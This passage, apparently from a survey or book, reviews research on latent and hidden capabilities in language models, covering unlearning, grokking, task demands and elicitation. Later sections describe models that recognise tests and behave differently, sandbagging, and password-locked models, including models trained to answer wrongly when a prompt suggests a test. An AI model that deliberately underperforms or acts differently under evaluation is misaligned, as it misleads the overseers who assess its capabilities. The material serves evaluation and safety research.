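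One experiment used 4,096 secret codes, each with its own name and its own list of replacements for the same 40 symbols. Some training documents gave the list for a code, some showed a message and its encoded version, and some did both. For certain codes, a few symbols appeared in the list but never in an encoded message. After training, a transformer could recite a code's list from its name. It could also encode messages made of those few symbols when the list was in the prompt, but almost never without it. Training had required the model to predict the lists word for word, so it had not ignored them.

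A second experiment tested whether a model could reverse statements it had learned in training. The training text contained 20,000 statements about invented things, such as "X contains Y", and the reversed versions of all but 200 of them. The model could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, but even after training on 19,800 examples of reversal, it scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals.

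Lampinen and colleagues then put the relevant training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, and the model did very well on both tasks. But it first had to learn how to use such documents. When no training document had one part that helped to predict another, success fell to about 12 percent on the reversals and 6 percent on the codes. The experimenters also chose the right document for the model, whereas a working system would have to find it.

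Their closest counterpart to the rat experiments used mazes with 20 objects each. The agents learned routes to 15 of the objects and passed the other five many times on the way. When they later had to go to one of those five, they did much worse than when going to one of the 15. Reminders of earlier journeys helped, but their performance was still far from perfect.

Models can sometimes overcome this weakness by association. If most birds in the training text have wings, a model can guess that eagles do without having stored the fact. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that something similar explains why a chatbot could reply in German after training on descriptions of Pangolin, though they note that success in such experiments is usually low.

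A model that had never seen the code would benefit just as much from having the list in the prompt, so by the comparison above the saving is zero. The trained model's success with the list is therefore not evidence that it had an unexpressed ability to encode the symbols. A better test would be to prompt the model to write out the list from memory before it encodes the message. An untrained model couldn't do that, but the trained one should be able to, since it could do each half separately. If it succeeded, encoding in two stages would be an unexpressed capability, while encoding in one stage would be absent, even though the weights contain all the information it requires.

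Experiments with invented facts can make a model seem less capable than it is. After fine-tuning on two invented facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine them without writing out the intermediate step. But they could combine an invented fact with one they had learned in pretraining. Failing to combine newly taught facts therefore doesn't show that a model can't reason this way.

### Gains without reward

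Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had chatbots write four answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, then trained them on all four equally without checking whether any was right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chatbot, improved from 23.0 to 64.4 percent on GSM8K. They then began rewarding correct answers. Across six mathematics tests, the model finished with an average of 41.3 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for one rewarded throughout. They compare these results to the latent learning of Tolman's rats in the maze.

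The comparison is loose. The rats took in new information from the maze as they walked, but the chatbot was given only questions and its own answers, so it had little chance to learn new mathematics. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something already in the model. The chatbot was also not a passive observer, because its own behaviour produced the training data.

Answer format is the likeliest explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model started at 23.0 percent, below its smaller relatives, which scored 45.6 percent with 3 billion parameters and 26.8 percent with 1 billion. Meta reported 84.5 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The model probably could do school arithmetic but often presented its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. The training prompts for the Llama models did not specify a format, while those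 for the Qwen models asked for the final answer in a box. The Qwen models' scores on GSM8K hardly changed, with the largest model going from 91.6 to 91.0 percent.

The training method may also have favoured tidier answers. Xiong and colleagues give every answer the same credit, but their formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. Write π(*o*) for the probability that the model gives answer *o*, and |*o*| for the answer's length. When a model starts training on its own answers, the average direction of the update is

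$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\,\nabla \log \pi(o)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\right]$$

where 𝔼 is an average over the answers the model writes and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights. The right-hand side points towards a higher average of 1/|*o*|, and so towards shorter answers. Without the division by length, the updates would cancel out on average. Training that looks unrewarded is therefore, at least at first, a mild reward for brevity. A model that tended to ramble on after solving a problem, or to run out of space, would score higher without getting any better at mathematics. Reading its answers before and after training would show whether that happened here.

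A similar pattern appears in tests where a model operates a phone by choosing among nine kinds of action. On one such test, training without reward raised the share of correct choices from 38.3 to 67.3 percent for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 55.7 to 57.7 percent for one with 7 billion. Xiong and colleagues think weaker models are easier to change. The pattern would also appear if the smaller model did not reliably choose from the required list of actions before training.

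Some of the smaller gains may be noise, because Xiong and colleagues report the version of each model with the best average test score. One of the tests, AMC23, has only 40 problems, so a gain of 12.5 points is five problems. Their proof that training without reward should help comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that wherever the model's current preferences differ from its original ones, they favour better words.

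Lampinen and Xiong use "latent learning" for different things, so their findings don't conflict. Lampinen's models had learned facts but couldn't apply them to a new task, while Xiong's became better at showing what they could already do. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 88.5 percent whether it received rewards from the start or only after an unrewarded phase.

### Filtering and unlearning

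Developers sometimes want a capability to be absent. For example, they may not want a model to know things that would help someone make a biological weapon. They can filter the relevant documents out of the pretraining text, or try *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Either method can make a model fail the same test.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell whether the knowledge is gone. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. If a model gets the remaining facts right, it can't have learned them from the retraining, so they must still have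 been in its weights. With current unlearning methods, retraining recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

The design avoids the main problem with using retraining as a test, because the retraining examples don't contain the answers. A model that had never been trained on the facts might learn the style of the questions, but it could only guess the years. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looks more effective on facts recently added by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining, so tests that use newly added facts may make a method seem safer than it is.

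In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out documents on biology that could help someone cause harm from some models' training data. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the missing material and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining.

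The elicitation criterion would predict this difference in the amount of retraining needed. Retraining an unlearned model can restore facts that the new examples never mention, while a filtered model has to learn each fact from the new text. The filtered model is, in effect, the comparison model that researchers usually lack, with the same design as the unfiltered model but no exposure to the material.

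A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could draw on dangerous material in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. The models had learned to read and reason from the rest of their training text and lacked only the facts.

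## Why do standard tests miss what a model has learned?

When O'Brien's filtered models failed questions about dangerous biology, the researchers knew why, because they had chosen the training text. Someone who tests a finished model usually has only its score. A low score may mean that the model never learned the material, but even a model that hides nothing may score low because of the scoring rule, the form of the questions, or when in training it was tested. Tests also miss some abilities because nobody asks about them.

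### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests accept an answer only if it matches the right one exactly. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long, and the model has the same chance of getting each token right as long as the earlier ones were right. The chances then multiply, as they did for the ten-step solution:

| Chance of getting each token right | Prediction loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
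|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

From the first row to the third, the loss falls by almost half while the score stays close to zero. Small tests make the improvement even harder to see. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of answering each question correctly has about a 90 percent chance of getting all of 100 questions wrong, so it will usually score the same as a model that has learned nothing.

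This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives multi-step reasoning as an example. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring. When they replaced exact matches with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability of each token, performance mostly improved smoothly with size. They also deliberately produced artificial jumps in networks that process images.

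According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some jumps could be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and denies that the claimed abilities disappear when researchers change the measure. It also objects that Schaeffer and his co-authors used a very strict threshold for counting an ability as emergent when they checked BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

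The jump in usefulness is real, since a person who needs a ten-digit account number gains nothing from a model that gets half the digits right. But the model may have learned something before the jump. Partial credit can also mislead. A model that chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 on each digit of a sum. If it learns only that the answer consists of digits, its loss drops to 2.3, although it still can't add.

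### A network that learned to add before it showed it

Finer scoring doesn't help if what a network has learned is not yet affecting its answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied such a case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from zero at 113, as the hours on a clock do at 12, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

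The network soon answered every training question correctly but still failed on questions it had not seen. Nanda and colleagues kept training it on the same training questions, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

By studying the finished network's weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For a question *a* + *b*, each possible answer *c* then gets a score of roughly

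$$\sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where *k* takes five values that the network settled on in training: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If *c* is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A single value of *k* would leave near-ties. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five values weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

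The five values of *k* correspond to five frequencies in the network's output. Removing any one of them made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better. Nanda and colleagues used this to construct two measures that they could apply to earlier versions of the network. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions when the five are removed, which stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers. These measures divide the training into three phases:

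- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorises. Its excluded loss falls along with its training loss, and its restricted loss stays high.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the method for adding forms. Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, but the ordinary training and test losses stay flat.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the network discards its memorised answers, and its test loss suddenly drops.

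The likely cause is *weight decay*, a common part of training that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. This favours solutions with small weights, and a general method for adding needs smaller weights than memorising nearly 4,000 separate answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later explanation of grokking as a competition between these two solutions. That explanation correctly predicted that a network can also go back from generalising to memorising.

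The usual loss curves barely changed for 8,000 passes, even though the model was already forming its method for adding. Filtering the model's output was enough to reveal that method. The filter can't have supplied the method, because the same filter did not help during the first 1,400 passes.

But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to keep only because they had studied the finished network, and they could not have predicted when the test score would jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures this way, after training. The delay also depended on having little data, and with enough training questions, the gap between training and test performance disappeared. Language models are trained on far more varied text, so such a clear delay may be less common in pretraining, although other researchers have found grokking outside arithmetic.

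### Pictures that ordinary prompts could not produce

A model may also learn to do something before it learns to do it on request. Park, Okawa and colleagues showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), using small diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. They trained the models on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which never appeared in training. To draw it, a model had to control colour and size separately. The researchers wrote the prompts as lists of numbers standing for colour and size, and used a trained classifier to judge the results.

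At first, the models drew one of the familiar kinds of circle instead. For example, if the sizes in the training pictures differed more clearly than the colours, a model tended to draw a small red circle. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs began to produce small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, but others did not learn to.

Park and colleagues then tried two other ways of producing the picture with the same models. In the first, they changed a model's internal representation of the prompt by adding or subtracting the part that stood for a concept such as blue. In the second, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt itself, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Some models could therefore draw a small blue circle about 2,000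 steps before ordinary prompts produced one, and others could draw one although ordinary prompts never worked.

Neither method worked before about step 6,000, so the intervention was not simply making the circle blue by itself. By the elicitation criterion, the capability was absent at first and then present but unexpressed. Park and colleagues also took the prompt-processing component of a fully trained model, which responded to ordinary prompts, and put it into earlier versions of the model. Ordinary prompts then worked from roughly the same point in training as the other two methods. This suggests that after step 6,000 the models mostly learned to connect the prompt to an ability they already had.

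With photographs of celebrities, the delay lasted for the whole experiment. A model trained without pictures of women in hats did not produce such a picture from an ordinary prompt in 2 million steps, although interventions began to produce them after about 500,000.

Incomplete descriptions may be one cause of such delays. People seldom mention that a strawberry is red. Park and colleagues show an image generator that included a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. To imitate the missing descriptions, they removed the word *red* from half of the prompts for red triangles and then asked for a blue triangle. Exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. A system that learns by watching has to cope with such omissions all the time, because people leave out what their listeners can take for granted.

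Park and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking because the hidden ability appeared suddenly, whereas in grokking the method for adding grew gradually. They also caution that their evidence comes mainly from artificial pictures with two simple features, and call for more work on how far it applies to real data. Their result is still good evidence that a model that fails an ordinary prompt, even one as simple as a colour and a size, may have the ability being tested.

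### Questions that demand other skills

Months before babies can say the name of an object, they look towards it when someone else names it. A test that required them to speak would miss words they understand. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements *task demands*. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) measured the effect of these demands on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

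Hu and Frank used two kinds of reasoning problem to compare writing an answer with choosing one. One was a puzzle about patterns of digits. The other was a trick question, such as what a coat costs if a coat and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The right answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. In the harder version of the test, the model had to write the answer. In the easier one, Hu and Frank only checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives they supplied.

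For grammar and word prediction, researchers compared the model's probabilities with its answers to explicit questions, such as whether sentence 1 or sentence 2 was more grammatical. To answer that question, a model has to understand it and match the sentence it prefers to its number, and neither skill is part of knowing grammar.

The models generally did better when the task demanded less, and the difference tended to be greater for smaller models. Hu and Frank measured the difference in log odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On this scale, an improvement from 98 to 99 percent is much larger than one from 50 to 51, so the difference doesn't shrink just because a large model's scores are close to 100 percent.

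The link with size was statistically significant for the digit puzzles, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions. The gap also stayed fairly flat across the Pythia models, which had trained on much less text than the others. Hu and Frank also tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the digit puzzles and word prediction at ten points in its training. For both, the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier.

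An easier format can also overstate a model's ability. On the trick questions, the smallest models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred unusual answers to both. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. A small model can therefore pass the two-way choice because it has no strong preference for the tempting answer, even if it can't solve the problem. Choosing can also be harder than writing. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did worse at choosing answers, perhaps because the study used wrong options designed to be hard to reject.

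BabyLM models are much smaller than any that Hu and Frank tested and were trained on much less text. If the trend they found continues at smaller sizes, asking such a model about grammar could miss most of what it has learned. The usual BLiMP procedure avoids this problem by directly comparing the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. Chatbots handle questions much better, but information can still be lost before the answer is produced. In the concept-injection experiments, one chatbot's internal signal that something had been injected faded in the last few layers.

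### Abilities that nobody looked for

Even a well-designed test covers only the abilities its designers thought of. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) studies an ability that few testers would think to look for. A Wikipedia article usually helps a model predict other text better than a post on the forum 4chan does. The paper tests whether a model that learns such a difference then learns new facts more readily from the better source.

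They fine-tuned a base model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that gave famous people made-up names. Each statement began with one of two random strings that marked its source. In *qwerty xyz Cleopatra*, for example, *qwerty* is the tag for the source and *xyz* is Cleopatra's new name. The training text also contained questions and answers that used the new names. The answers agreed with every statement from one source and contradicted every statement from the other.

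In a second round of training, the model saw statements about new names, again with both tags but without any questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new names. The model more often answered as if a statement was true when it carried the reliable source's tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions with new random tags. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, so the model must have learned from the first round which one was reliable.

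The usual methods of monitoring a model would have missed this. The training loss was nearly the same for statements from both sources. An ordinary quiz would have shown that the model knew only some of the facts, and the pattern would have been visible only to someone who sorted the answers by source. Even a probe of the model's activations did no better than chance at identifying which tag had introduced a name, although it succeeded when the name came before the tag.

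How the ability works is unclear. When the researchers asked the model directly whom a new name referred to, it did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. The experiment also used artificial data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the same happens with the text real models learn from.

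Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), uses the term *implicit capability* for an ability that a model gains from standard training without being trained specifically for it. In the thesis's second example, a model's activations reflect when it learned something. Krasheninnikov fine-tuned models on several sets of facts, one after another, and the average activations for each set lay along a line in the order of training. Krasheninnikov's *Fresh in Memory* reports that a probe could tell early facts from late ones about 90 percent of the time, and that differences in loss or model confidence did not seem to explain this.

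This record is information about the model's own past that it could not have read in the training text. A self-model also has to be usable, and at first there was no evidence that the model could report this information. After fine-tuning on examples, it could name the training stage about 80 percent of the time for facts that were not in the examples. The examples taught it how to report the stage but did not contain the answers.

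Some AI safety researchers argue that tests of chatbots are especially likely to miss what a model infers about who wrote a text. A base model may reveal such guesses when it continues a document in the writer's voice. Chatbots are usually asked specific questions instead, and post-training can make them less likely to speculate.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current chatbots who had written a text, without giving them web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so the model can't have memorised them. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users.

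A model's ability to identify a text's author depends on how much of that author's other writing it probably saw in pretraining. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of none of 91 stories by unknown authors. Its ratings of how familiar it was with each author predicted its success. It named the writer of 92 percent of stories by authors it rated as very familiar and of fewer than 2 percent of texts by those it rated as completely unfamiliar. A test that only counted correct names would miss this useful self-knowledge.

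These results partly answer the complaint about chatbots, since a plain question is now enough to reveal the ability and the models rarely refuse. But they don't show that earlier tests missed an equally strong ability. Desai and colleagues also tested 72 models on whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas and which of them had written its words. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27 percent of texts, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the best current model scored 91 percent. Much of the ability therefore seems to be new, at least on this related task.

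### Old models and missing details

A published failure is evidence about one model under particular conditions, but readers often take it as evidence about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines how far published tests lag behind the best available models.

Researchers found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

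The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 percent of the papers with full text available gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points. There is still a lag, but it may be much smaller than the main figure.

Missing details about the test itself may matter more. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of specific models. Only 21.2 percent of full texts on models that can reason step by step before answering reported whether this feature was on. Readers of the rest can't tell whether a model failed at its best or with a major feature switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that on some tasks the method of eliciting a model's abilities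 made more difference than the model's version.

Small handicaps can also add up. In one of Gringras and Salahshoor's illustrations, nine features of a test, such as the prompt and the available tools, each cut performance by 10 percent. If the effects are independent, the model shows only 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent, of what it could do. Real handicaps interact, as they acknowledge, and a good tool may make up for a poor prompt.

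They did not repeat the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model or more careful elicitation. They also looked for an asymmetry between positive and negative findings but could not establish one. Their results therefore justify checking the conditions behind any reported failure before generalising from it, but not assuming that the failure would disappear.

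### When a model recognises a test

The causes described so far can all affect a system that has no information about being tested. The network that learned to add had no such information, and Park's image models only turned lists of numbers into pictures. Current chatbots may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model that can infer from a prompt who is asking, and why, has part of what it needs to do this. But a model that can infer who wrote a prompt may still not recognise a test, and one that does may behave as usual.

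Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that current models are likely to recognise tests and that developers' reports overstate the reliability of their assessments of model behaviour.

A model may behave differently in a test without planning to deceive. Post-training exposes models to many exam-like questions, and a model may have learned to answer those differently from ordinary conversation. Recognising a test could also raise a model's score instead of lowering it, for instance if the model takes more care. Finer scoring or a simpler question format may not correct for this, because the model could recognise the improved test too.

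## Can hidden capabilities be found, or shown to be absent?

When a careful test finds no sign of an ability, either the model lacks it or the test was too weak to bring it out. Researchers can measure how strong a method of elicitation is by trying it on models that they have built with a known hidden ability. Most of these are *password-locked* models, which do well on a task when the prompt contains a certain password and badly when it doesn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it shows what an ordinary test would find. A method has to raise the second score without using the password. Its recovery rate is

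$$\frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{score without password}}{\text{score with password} - \text{score without password}}$$

If a model scores 90 percent with the password and 30 percent without it, a method that raises the lower score to 75 percent has recovered 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 percent of them.

### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned locked models on correct answers, with no password in the prompt, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. On tasks with long answers, such as programs or mathematics solutions, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so by the elicitation criterion the ability was already present but unexpressed. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps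 because a single letter gives a model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the answers came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up performing better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they could with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a test by Anthropic, which had used examples from an earlier version of Claude to bring out dangerous capabilities in Claude 3.

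Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, even when each had its own password. This helps an evaluator who has no correct answers for the task that concerns them most. But training on examples from a subject that wasn't part of the locking helped much less.

If nobody can write a correct answer but someone can recognise one, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, but only when the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to earn some rewards. It worked less well in mathematics, where the ordinary answers were very poor.

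### Changing the activations

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared three methods for eliciting hidden capabilities: prompting, fine-tuning and *steering*, which adds a vector to a model's activations. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions and steering did not, but in the hardest case, which involved writing code, only fine-tuning worked. They recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

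Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, dispute the verdict on steering. (*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability.) They recorded a model's activations when it was doing its best and when it was underperforming, and found the direction that leads from one average to the other. A model's position along this direction is a single number. Steering adds a fixed amount to that number, whatever it was before, while Le and colleagues set it to the value it has when the model does its best:

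$$h \mapsto h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

Here *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the direction, which has length 1. The formula replaces the current position, *h*ᵀ*v*, with a new position, *t*\*.

In a small Qwen model, the position was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. Gradually raising it hardly changed the score until it reached about 30, where the hidden ability appeared almost all at once. Setting the position to zero, a common way of removing a feature from a model, therefore recovered only about a third of the hidden performance on average. Adding too small a vector fails for the same reason.

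Le and colleagues made this change at a few layers in each of several kinds of model:

| Models with a hidden ability | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Eleven locked models, school science questions | 94 to 101% |
| Two Mistral models that Hofstätter's team had locked | 94% and 99% |
| A Gemma model that Hofstätter's team had locked | 44% |
| Three models specialised in code, programming problems | 92 to 105% |
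| A general-purpose model, programming problems | 39% |
| A circuit-broken model | −11% |

Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent on the eleven locked models. A rate above 100 percent means the model did slightly better than with the password, and a negative rate means it did worse than before.

A *circuit-broken* model has an extra defence that disrupts its activations as it runs. With the password, one such model still performed almost as well as it had originally, so the ability was intact, yet even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19 percent of the hidden performance. A similar model from Hofstätter's team seemed to recover 89 percent when judged only by the answer letter it preferred, but much of what it wrote was incoherent. Counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35 percent.

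The method needs a few examples of the model doing its best. Two such examples and two of the model underperforming were enough to recover 97 percent. The examples could come from a harmless subject, since a direction found with school science questions also brought out withheld knowledge of hazardous biology. But directions found in models prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing from password-locked models, so an evaluator who doesn't know why a model underperforms may have no suitable examples. *Activation Flow* (2026) tries to fill this gap by constructing the target activations from a few correct answers and the locked model's own activations.

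Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, switched off parts of the network instead. They gave four models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, a reason to answer questions wrongly. Some of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, became less closely linked in activity to related heads when the model underperformed. Switching these off recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. When the models were not underperforming, it lowered their scores by at most 1.25 percentage points.

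### Hidden by design or by accident

Researchers had made all of these models underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues used locked models partly because few natural examples were known. In one natural example they mention, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

High recovery rates on locked models may not carry over to natural cases. A natural failure may depend on context in more complicated ways than a lock, which can follow one simple rule. In most of their experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues gave a model extra training on the task before locking it, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. When they built the lock into small networks from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. Locked models also attempt the task by imitating poor answers to it, which gives reinforcement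 learning attempts to improve. A model with a natural hidden ability might never attempt the task.

Some natural cases should be easier because nothing in the model hides the ability. The Llama chatbot could probably already do school arithmetic but presented its answers poorly, and it needed only some training on its own answers. The image models are more like the locked models. They could draw a small blue circle before ordinary prompts produced one, and changing their internal representation of the prompt brought out the ability. Such methods can therefore also work when nobody has deliberately hidden an ability, but we have too few natural cases to estimate how often they succeed.

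Le and colleagues tested an intermediate case. They used rewards to train models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt suggested a test, with no password involved. Their method recovered 95 to 101 percent. When the model wrote freely before answering, the method failed in three of four usable runs unless it also damaged the model's fluency.

Researchers know that a locked model had the ability before they started, but an ordinary model that improves after fine-tuning may have just learned it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) warns that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate latent abilities from newly learned ones, since a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from the same score. The type of training doesn't show which is which either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability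 Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen behaviour it already had. Researchers therefore still need the comparison with an unexposed model.

### Elicitation without the right answers

For some tasks, nobody has correct answers or can recognise them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that has a base model label a set of claims as true or false, then looks for labels that fit together.

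Suppose the claims are four sums, two right and two wrong. If the labels follow arithmetic, the model can work out each one from the other three, and might give it a probability of 0.9. If the labels are random, it can only guess, at 0.5. The logarithms of the four probabilities add up to −0.42 in the first case and −2.77 in the second, so the method prefers the labels that follow arithmetic. The full score is

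$$U = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled claims}) - I$$

where *y*ᵢ is the label on claim *x*ᵢ, *I* counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Two different answers to one question that are both labelled true count as a contradiction. Without *I*, the method could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

There are too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the method typically starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally when it doesn't, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on its own labels.

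Even with a highly optimised prompt, Llama 3 base models were often no better than chance at checking solutions to school mathematics problems or recognising common misconceptions. After this procedure, they did about as well as models fine-tuned on the correct labels. In another task, the models identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 60 percent for people. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they deleted the correct labels from their files and ran the experiments again. One of the researchers also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

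This is good evidence that the base models had learned much of what these tasks require from prediction alone, though some of the test questions may have been in their training text. The fine-tuning used no outside labels, so it is very unlikely to have taught the models which claims were true.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method had to fail. The model judged which of two poems was better, where the right answer was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. A large Llama model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word *sun*, but nothing in the task indicated that this was the standard, so the concept was not what Wen and colleagues call *salient* to the model. A chance score from this method may therefore mean only that the model applied a different concept from the one the researcher intended.

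### What a probe can show

A probe reads a model's activations directly, so it can find information that never appears in the model's answers. But a probe is also trained, so it may learn to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels *walk* as a verb. The language model's activations may contain information about the word's role in the sentence, or the probe may have memorised that *walk* goes with the label *verb*. Hewitt and Liang's *control task* measures how well a probe can memorise labels. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that *walk* might always count as a preposition, and train a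 probe on those labels. Because the labels are random, the language model would not have learned them, and the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scores about 94 percent on the real labels and 74 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity is about 20 points. The paper questions the reasoning behind control tasks, because success on random labels may not come from the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify each word may make random labels easier to memorise, so low selectivity isn't always due to the probe. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, low selectivity leaves open what the probe relied on. It does not show that the information is missing. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural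 networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech.

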